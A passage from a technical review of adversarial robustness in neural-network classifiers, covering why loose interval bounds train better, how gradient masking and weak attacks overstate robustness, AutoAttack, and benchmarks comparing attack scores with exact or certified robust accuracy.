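|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | No | No |

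IBP is by far the loosest and gives the best result in both columns. Because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, it can certify any set of weights that IBP can. With perfect training, hBox could not do worse, so its lower score must come from gradient descent finding worse weights.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity. Suppose a network has a single weight v and outputs 1 + ReLU(x + v), where x ranges from −1 to 1. For v between −1 and 1, the lowest output is exactly 1. IBP computes this bound exactly, and so does CROWN when v is at most 0. Just above v = 0, CROWN's lower line switches from 0 to x + v, and its bound drops from 1 to almost 0. At v = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 and its gradient points towards a larger v, even though a slightly smaller v would restore the bound to 1. In a large network, such jumps can occur at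 every unstable ReLU.

The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the IBP bound is piecewise linear. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds divide by u − l at each unstable ReLU, so they become ratios of polynomials. For a network with two ReLU layers of 100 units, the degree of those polynomials can reach 60,000 by the team's worst-case count. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck, which would explain why DeepZ does badly even though its loss is continuous.

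Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP in several ways to vary discontinuity on its own. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount on each side. The others widened it by an amount that jumped as the interval's limits moved, but never exceeded the fixed amount. When the fixed amount was 2, the first version reached 73.4 per cent certified accuracy on MNIST. The version with the fewest jumps reached 78.3 per cent because its intervals were tighter. Accuracy fell to 68.0 per cent with a hundred times as many jumps, and to 11.3 per cent with a thousand times as many, which is about what a network would score by always answering "1". Tightness and continuity therefore both matter, and which matters more depends on the setting. The team also tried to repair the tighter abstractions one property at a time, but the repairs often damaged another property, and none of the repaired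 versions beat IBP.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) reach a similar explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* by treating IBP as a linear method whose lines all have slope zero. In other linear methods, the slopes of the final bound depend on the weights and may change sharply from one update to the next. The team proves a limit on how much the loss gradient can change in one update. Two of its terms measure how fast these slopes change, and both are zero for IBP. A higher limit does not prove that the tighter methods have less stable gradients, but in the team's measurements on CIFAR-10, the gradients of CAP and CROWN-IBP were less stable than those of IBP. Both methods began with lower losses than IBP while ε was small, but IBP had the lower loss by the time ε reached 8/255.

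The paradox is weaker for small regions. With a fairly shallow CIFAR-10 network, Lee and colleagues obtained these certified accuracies:

| ε | IBP | CAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 51.50% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 26.98% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 17.93% |

In the earlier comparison, researchers verified each network with the bound used to train it, which puts IBP at a disadvantage. Balauca and colleagues instead used one complete verifier for every network. At ε = 2/255, a five-layer network trained with DeepPoly still scored higher than one trained with IBP (53.16 against 45.36 per cent), although IBP was slightly ahead on a three-layer network. The claim that looser abstractions usually train better therefore applies mainly to large ε, where tight methods require a long and unstable increase in the size of the region during training.

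### How IBP training tightens its own bounds

IBP's smooth loss is easy to minimise, and training changes the network until the initially loose intervals are tight enough to certify inputs. Gowal and colleagues checked their trained networks with IBP alone and with a far more precise verifier. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP certified 91.79 per cent of inputs and the more precise verifier certified 91.95 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 31.56 and 32.04 per cent at ε = 8/255, but the gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where they were 44.12 and 50.02 per cent.

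In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out which weights make the IBP bounds exact. They first consider two affine layers with no ReLU, where the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε. The IBP radius is |W₂||W₁|ε, because IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices. If an input reaches an output through two hidden units, with effects of +3 and −2, the combined effect is 1, but IBP adds their sizes and gets 5. The two radii are equal only when all the paths from any given input to any given output have effects of the same sign.

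This is a severe restriction. In a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs of the inputs' overall effects on the outputs can vary freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100. Networks learn many useful features by letting positive and negative contributions cancel, and IBP training penalises this cancellation.

Mao and colleagues measure how close a network comes to meeting the condition by dividing the exact box's width by the IBP box's width. A ratio of 1 means that IBP is exact. In two randomly initialised affine layers with 500 hidden units between them, the ratio is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights, as Shi and colleagues do, stops the intervals from exploding but leaves this ratio unchanged, because both boxes shrink together. Only training raises it. For networks with ReLUs, the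 team calculates the ratio for very small boxes around each input, with the following results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | ε | Ratio | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% |

The loss of natural accuracy is large, but some of it is avoidable. At ε = 2/255, one method used an attack to choose a small part of the region and passed only that part through IBP. Its ratio was 0.182, yet it reached 57.7 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 51.3 per cent for full IBP. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network also helped a little, raising IBP's certified accuracy at this ε from 55.85 to 56.18 per cent. Adding depth beyond seven layers did not help.

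### What intervals can and cannot represent

Despite these restrictions, networks that IBP can certify can in principle be expressive enough to be useful. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that any continuous function can be approximated as closely as desired by a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are also as close as desired to the function's true range. Mao and colleagues cite this result along with a 2022 result by Mirman and colleagues that IBP cannot precisely analyse networks for functions with points of non-invertibility. The absolute value |x| is a simple example, since it turns around at zero. Written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it has the true range 0 to 1 on the region from −1 to 1, but IBP gives 0 to 2. Together, the two results imply that a more elaborate network can make this excess as small as desired but cannot eliminate it.

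Mao and colleagues also describe how narrow layers limit IBP. Suppose the data vary in only 100 directions within a much larger space. A linear layer with 100 units can compress the data, and a second linear layer can restore every point perfectly. But for a typical choice of directions, IBP returns a box about 64 times as wide as the input box. Even the smallest box containing the exact result is about 8 times as wide as the input. Networks for IBP training therefore need wide layers, even when the data are simple.

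None of these results gives a practical way to find the weights. Baader and colleagues proved that a suitable network exists, and Jovanović and colleagues note that actual training achieves certified accuracy far below that theoretical limit.

### Smoothing the loss of tighter abstractions

If tight bounds fail because their loss is jagged, smoothing the loss should help. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at the current weights with its average over weights drawn from a normal distribution centered on them. A jump then becomes a slope that gradient descent can follow, and narrow local minima become shallower. The effect depends on the distribution's standard deviation. In one test on a three-layer network, 10⁻⁶ left the bad minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

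Computing the exact average takes too much computation, so the team tried two approximations. The more faithful one, PGPE, measures the loss at pairs of randomly shifted weights and doesn't need the gradient of the bound. Training with PGPE reversed the ranking of the abstractions, and DeepPoly beat IBP at every ε tested. But IBP with ordinary gradients remained the best method for large regions.

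| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

The figures are certified accuracies for a three-layer network. The PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks and the others did not, so comparing the two kinds of run does not isolate the effect of smoothing. Comparing IBP with DeepPoly within the PGPE columns is fairer, and the result supports the view that optimisation was limiting the tighter bound.

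RGS, the approximation that needs less computation, averages the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights. It only doubles the computation needed for training, but it does not provably recover the smoothed gradient where the loss jumps. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, RGS raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy on the five-layer network from 53.16 to 54.91 per cent. A wider version of that network reached 59.34 per cent, while the best competing method reached 56.36 per cent on the same network. That method, which combines attacks with IBP, reached 63.24 per cent on a seven-layer network with about 14 times as many weights. Balauca and colleagues could not train a network that large with DeepPoly because computing the bounds took too much time and memory.

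## Why can a network that survives every attack still fail?

An attack can miss an existing error because it stops too soon, because the gradient gives it no useful direction, because its objective does not suit the defence, or because the errors occupy a very small part of the region. Running the same attack for longer fixes only some of these problems.

### Too few steps or restarts

In the example network with w = 4, the margin is 1 at x = 0.7, falls at a rate of 4 as x increases, and is negative above x = 0.95. Suppose PGD starts at x = 0.75, where the gradient does lead towards the errors, but takes steps of only 0.01. After ten steps it has reached x = 0.85, where the margin is still 0.4, and a tester who stops there will count the network as robust. The attack needs 21 steps to get past 0.95.

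PGD never reaches the errors from the 85 per cent of starting points below 0.7, however many steps it takes. Ten random restarts therefore all miss with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent, and it takes 29 restarts to bring that below 1 per cent. The gradient still helps, because ten random guesses without it would all miss with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 78 per cent.

Restarts matter in published tests too. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that repeating an attack can often reduce measured accuracy by 10 per cent or more. The number of steps is a less reliable guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few iterations when the step size is fixed. Very small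 steps delay this but do not give better results.

### Gradients that carry no information

PGD also fails under gradient masking, when the gradient is zero, random or misleading. The errors still exist, but following the gradient does not lead to them.

Large scores alone can make PGD fail. Multiplying both scores of the example network by 1,000 changes no predictions, but it raises the margin at x = 0.75 from 0.8 to 800. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(800)), which a computer rounds to zero. PGD then stays at x = 0.75, although this was a good starting point with the original scores. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made the test much more accurate.

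In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, an effect they called obfuscated gradients. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

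Some of these defences contained a step with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as normal but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. Other defences changed the image or the network at random, so a single gradient applied to only one random draw. For these, the team averaged the gradient over many draws. A third group passed each image through a long clean-up procedure before classifying it, which made the gradient vanish or explode. For these, the team either used an approximation again or searched over different variables.

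| Defence | Obstacle to the gradient | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | No usable derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | No usable derivative | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | No usable derivative, some randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
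| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Long clean-up procedure | 46% | 9% |

The team broke six of the seven defences completely. Against the seventh, an MNIST defence, the attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time. The two papers without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and the team could not reduce their claimed robustness. The CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack to 30 per cent, because the attack used in training did not work well against the encoding.

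Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- Enlarging the region does not make the attack more successful.

The example network would show the fourth sign, since about 2,500 of 100,000 random points would be errors. But a network can have masked gradients without showing any of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case.

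### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can also produce unintended gradient masking. The best-known case arises when developers save computation by training on one-step FGSM examples instead of PGD examples. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under FGSM stays high. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting.

The collapse is abrupt. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly dropped around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent in a single pass. The training log did not show the collapse because it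 recorded only the loss on FGSM examples.

A network with one ReLU is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the clean input is x = 0, the region runs from −1 to 1, and the margin is

m(x) = 1 − 4x + 8·ReLU(x − 0.5).

At x = 0 the margin is 1 and the loss increases with x, so FGSM jumps to x = 1. The margin there is also 1, so training on that point reveals no error. But the margin falls to −1 at x = 0.5, and the network is wrong everywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches x = 0.5 in two steps. FGSM misses the errors because it takes a single step, and the margin stops falling and starts rising halfway through that step.

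If the coefficient 8 becomes 9, the margin at x = 1 rises to 1.5, so the attack lowers the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports such cases in real training. A few of these abnormal examples appeared before the collapse, which suggests that the network was already slightly distorted. The paper's proposed method penalises changes in these examples during training.

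Other remedies change the starting point. One, described in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024), starts at a random point in the region and takes a step of 1.25ε, which prevents the collapse at moderate ε. Another draws its starting point from a box twice as wide and works at larger ε, but the strongest settings also need a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each input. De Palma and colleagues themselves found that adding interval bounds to the training loss can prevent the collapse. A simpler precaution is to run PGD on a small batch during training and stop when accuracy falls.

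A standard attack immediately reveals catastrophic overfitting. But this failure shows that a network can have low loss on the attack used in training and still have almost no robustness.

### Attacks that do not suit the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defences with attacks they described as adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 defences from recent machine-learning conferences to represent a range of ideas, and broke every one. They sent their results to the developers, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

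One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the scores jump and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient nearby. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the developers had reported 50.0 per cent accuracy for an adversarially trained version under attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD, but the loss fluctuated and the attack found adversarial examples apparently by chance. They then estimated the overall slope by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16 per cent.

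Another defence was designed to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the network's scores changed in an unusual way. This method easily catches ordinary attacks. PGD produces images that the network misclassifies with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images so close to a decision boundary that noise alters the prediction. Running PGD for more steps could make its images even easier to detect by raising the confidence further.

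Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's goal to reproducing the scores of an ordinary image from another class. The detection rate fell from the 71.4 per cent the developers had reported to 17 per cent with one source of noise and 10 per cent with ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the network misclassified every image and the detector caught none of them.

These attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had used and needed no new techniques. The difficult part was working out what each defence depended on, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

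### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Still, a fixed test treats every network the same way and doesn't depend on how skilfully developers attack their own work. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to provide such a test, starting from two faults they had found in PGD.

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size instead of keeping it fixed. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. This lets it explore the region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

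To deal with the scale of the scores, they replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(s_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The numerator is the margin. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 1,000, so the loss does not change.

In tests on 43 networks, changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average accuracy more than replacing PGD with Auto-PGD did. PGD at its best general setting left an average accuracy of 54.84 per cent with cross-entropy and 50.47 per cent with DLR. Auto-PGD lowered these figures to 54.00 and 48.53 per cent.

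AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail in different ways. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and the other with a form of DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. A network counts as correct on an input only if all four attacks fail.

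Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 networks, the reduction exceeded 10 per cent. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### Errors in a tiny part of the region

With more inputs, a fault can be too small for any practical number of restarts to find. If it appears only when k inputs all fall within a fraction q of their ranges, and the gradient elsewhere gives no hint of it, n restarts all miss with probability

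(1 − qᵏ)ⁿ.

For ten inputs that must all exceed 0.7, k is 10 and q is 0.15. A thousand restarts then have about a 6 in a million chance of finding the fault, and a 50% chance would take about 120 million restarts. The usual warning signs may not reveal the fault either, since 100,000 random samples would almost certainly miss it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the regions where a network fails could be far smaller.

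This calculation does not show that training can produce a network with such pockets. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained such networks for *SoundnessBench*, to test verifiers on inputs known to have counterexamples. The counterexamples had to be hard to find because many verifiers run a quick attack before attempting a proof.

The team trained 26 small networks on synthetic data. Each input had 10, 25 or 75 random values between −1 and 1 and one of two random labels, and ε was 0.2 or 0.5. Each network had 20 inputs, whose regions did not overlap. In ten of the regions, the team chose a random point near a corner as the counterexample, with every value changed by 98 to 100 per cent of ε. The other ten regions had no planted error.

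Training then combined two opposing losses. The first pushed the network to misclassify each planted point, but stopped contributing once the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the error easier for attacks to find. The second was an adversarial training loss, using PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, that pushed the network to classify the rest of each region correctly. An update that removed one error tended to bring back an earlier one, so the team trained on the attack points from the latest 300 passes through the data.

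After training, the networks misclassified all 260 planted points, as intended. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every region with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples whose regions survived both attacks. At least seven of the ten planted counterexamples survived in 22 networks, while none survived in one network.

The result is clearest for the two vision transformers. In each, all ten counterexamples survived, and the attacks found no errors in the other ten regions. Each network therefore had an attack accuracy of 100 per cent on its 20 inputs, although its true robust accuracy was at most 50 per cent.

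The average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified point that PGD could find was 0.00026 in a convolutional network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 in a vision transformer with ε = 0.2. The convolutional network had 25 inputs, so a cube extending 0.00026 in every direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of one of its regions. The actual pockets may extend further in some directions, but random sampling is very unlikely to find anything on that scale.

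Verifiers should have reported no proof for any of the 206 regions. Zhou and colleagues tested four, including two versions of Marabou, and three of the four wrongly reported proofs:

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | False proofs on those networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | Two with average pooling | 7 of 10 |
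| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | Two with average pooling | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou 2023 | One with tanh units, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
| Marabou 2024 | None (could not run the transformers) | 0 |
| PyRAT | None (could not run the transformers) | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a fault in auto_LiRPA, the software library that computes their bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its mean, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. The developers have since corrected this. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

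The verifiers sometimes found errors that the attacks had missed. When α,β-CROWN divided the input region into smaller pieces, it found counterexamples for an average of 65 per cent of the hidden cases in the two networks with sigmoid units. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the annual verification contest now includes a set of problems based on the same idea.

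Zhou and colleagues built these networks to hide errors from attacks, so their results show that hidden errors are possible but not how often they occur. One comparison suggests that hiding them takes some effort. When the team trained only on the newest attack points, as ordinary adversarial training does, no planted counterexample stayed hidden in any of four settings, each repeated with five random seeds. That is mildly reassuring, but the networks were small, the data were random, and the comparison did not test for errors that nobody planted.

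### Has standard testing solved the problem?

One could argue that most of these failures are in the past, since image researchers now know about masking, test with AutoAttack and publish the scores on RobustBench. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists each network's AutoAttack score alongside its best known accuracy, which can be corrected when a stronger attack appears.

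The history of adversarial training supports this reply. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested but could not lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their CIFAR-10 network. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, though with limited protection against kinds of change not used in training. A standard test would also have exposed many of the early failures, because a defence whose accuracy falls from 50 per cent to zero under a better attack is unlikely to top a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack.

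AutoAttack gives weaker evidence of robustness for networks with unusual components. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD, one of its attacks, with six versions of ordinary PGD. Using cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where a crude step of 2ε worked better, so automatic tuning was least dependable on the defences that most need careful testing. Square Attack helps somewhat because it ignores gradients, but it has a limited number of tries and cannot be redesigned around a particular defence. The current RobustBench leader adds an operation that blocks some gradients, so an adaptive attack on it would be more informative than another run of AutoAttack.

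A fixed test also loses some of its value once developers use it to choose between designs. Choosing by score favours designs that are more robust, but also designs whose errors the four attacks miss.

An AutoAttack score is likely to be roughly right for an adversarially trained network of standard design. If the network has a new kind of layer, a random component or a detector, the score deserves much less trust until someone has designed an attack for that feature. Less is settled for multimodal systems that combine language models with image input. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet satisfactorily combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness for deployed multimodal systems.

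How accurate a robustness estimate needs to be depends on its use. De Palma and colleagues note that many practitioners consider robustness to a strong set of attacks sufficient, but that the possibility of an unseen attack casts doubt on such networks in safety-critical settings. Overstating robustness by one or two percentage points hardly affects a comparison between two training methods. When safety depends on a single input, the benchmark's average reliability is little help, because that input may be one of the few for which the attacks missed an adversarial example.

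## How far do attack scores overstate robustness when the truth can be checked?

Measuring how far an attack score overstates robustness requires knowing the true robust accuracy, or at least tight bounds on it. Researchers have found the true value for short texts by trying every permitted change, and for small image networks by running an exact verifier. For some larger networks, the upper bound from attacks is close to the lower bound from proofs. In these tests, attack scores overstated robust accuracy by 0 to 49 percentage points.

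### Trying every permitted change

Exhaustive accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly in every permitted version. It equals the true robust accuracy, because computing it means running the network on all of those versions. This is practical only if the set of versions is finite and fairly small, as it is for short texts with a few changes but not for images with the usual ε.

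Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, computed exhaustive accuracy for small convolutional networks on two tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative, and sorting AG News articles by topic. The permitted changes were either a few typos, each replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, or a few synonym substitutions.

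The number of versions grows quickly as more typos are allowed. "You've seen them a million times" has 26 letters with one possible typo each, so up to three typos give 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 versions. An SST sentence has at most 1,436,026 versions with up to three typos, but only 5,136 with up to three synonyms. For AG News, the maximum is 260,282 with two typos. A third typo would raise it to about 62 million, and the team found exhaustive testing infeasible beyond two.

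Huang and colleagues trained networks in four ways: on the original texts, with randomly changed texts added (data augmentation), with adversarial training, and with IBP. For the IBP networks, a box around the permitted versions would also have contained texts with every letter changed at once, so they used a tighter shape and switched to intervals after the first layer. They used the HotFlip attack for both adversarial training and measuring attack accuracy. HotFlip estimates from the gradient which replacements will raise the loss most.

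| Task and changes | Training | Natural accuracy | Attack accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 26.2 |
| | Augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 24.1 |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 49.1 |
| | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.0 |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 1.5 |
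| | Augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 1.1 |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 2.2 |
| | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 0.7 |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 10.3 |
| | Augmentation | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 5.5 |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 3.9 |
| | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.0 |

For typos in SST, adversarial training raised attack accuracy by 38.4 points but exhaustive accuracy by only 15.5, so the actual gain in robustness was less than half the gain measured by the attack. Someone choosing by attack accuracy would prefer the adversarially trained network to the IBP network, although the IBP network is robust on nearly three times as many sentences.

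Some of the errors that HotFlip missed were easy to find. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in the "a million times" sentence reverses the prediction. That sentence has only 26 possible single typos, so a tester could have found the error by trying them all. At least part of the 49-point gap therefore comes from a weak attack.

Huang and colleagues link the gap to the size of the region, which fits the much smaller gap for synonyms than for typos in SST. But size can't fully explain it, because the gap for adversarial training is only 1.7 points wider on AG News than for synonyms, although the AG News regions are about 50 times as large. The share of the text that changes may matter more than the number of versions, since two typos in a long article change a smaller share than three in a sentence.

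Augmenting the SST training data with random changes added only 3.4 points of exhaustive accuracy against typos. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) suggests a reason. Almost all the regions it examined contained adversarial examples, but in 90.66 per cent of regions a random word substitution had less than a one-in-ten chance of changing the prediction. If typos behave similarly, random training examples will rarely include the damaging ones.

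### Limits from both sides

Jia and colleagues could not test every permitted version of the film reviews they used, since a typical review has 10³¹ of them. Instead, they used a genetic attack to find an upper limit on the true accuracy and interval bound propagation (IBP) to find a lower one. The attack keeps 60 altered versions of a text and repeatedly changes and combines them over 40 rounds.

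The tests used 1,000 IMDB reviews and 9,824 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the network must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change every word of a review but only the second sentence of a pair. The researchers did not try adversarial training because running a search at every training step would have taken too long.

| Task and network | Training | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Largest possible overstatement (points) |
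|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 7.8 |
| | Augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 34.9 |
| | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8 |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% | 38.2 |
| | Augmentation | 68.5% | 7.7% | 60.8 |
| | IBP | 75.0% | 72.7% | 2.3 |

Only the IBP rows show both the true accuracy and the quality of the attack with any precision. The augmented IMDB network's true accuracy could be close to its attack score of 35.2 per cent or close to zero. The limits for the ordinary IMDB network are fairly close only because the attack reduced its score to 7.9 per cent, which cannot be more than 7.9 points too high.

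The IBP networks had lower natural accuracy than ordinarily trained networks, at 81 versus 89 per cent on IMDB and 79 versus 83 per cent on SNLI.

Jia and colleagues also examined the errors that the attack found on IMDB. On the IBP network, the attack usually either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. On the ordinary network, many errors required more changes, 15 in one example. Of the reviews the attack broke, the IBP network had originally given the correct class more than 70 per cent confidence in only 14 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the ordinary network. An attack easily finds errors like the IBP network's, and the certificates show that there can be few others.

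### Exact answers for small image networks

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their exact verifier, which treats each unstable ReLU as a yes-or-no choice and searches the combinations for an error. On five MNIST networks, the verifier either found an error or proved that none existed for each of the 10,000 test images. Four of the networks were trained with CAP, a certified training method, and one was adversarially trained with PGD.

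| Training | ε | Natural accuracy | PGD accuracy | True robust accuracy | Overstatement (points) | Breakable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 | 11% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 | 12% |
| CAP | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 | 18% |
| CAP | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 | 21% |
| CAP | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 | 43% |

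An image is breakable if the network classifies it correctly but some permitted change causes an error. PGD looks worse when judged by the share of breakable images it missed than by how much it overstated robustness. At ε = 0.1, PGD missed about one in nine breakable images on the CAP network, but there were so few breakable images that the score was off by only 0.27 points. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976 images, more than two fifths of the breakable ones.

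The overstatement was somewhat larger on a bigger CAP network with 48,064 ReLUs. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy under PGD attack was 80.30 per cent, while its true robust accuracy was between 75.81 and 75.88 per cent. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, accuracy under PGD attack was 51.77 per cent, and the verifier bounded the true figure between 49.80 and 50.16 per cent.

The team then measured how far each breakable image was from its nearest error. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε, probably because errors just inside the edge of the region take up little of it, so few starting points lead to them. This analysis used one random start per image, and more restarts would probably have found some of the missed errors. Tjeng and colleagues warned that training could push errors towards the edge, where PGD is more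 likely to miss them. Zhou and colleagues later planted their counterexamples there.

### Larger networks trained for certification

The networks Mao and colleagues trained for *CTBENCH* have over 10 million weights, and no one has determined for every test image whether an attack could succeed. But the gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy is narrow. The following results are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The last four methods combine attacks with interval bounds in different ways. MTL-IBP adds the PGD and IBP losses in fixed proportions.

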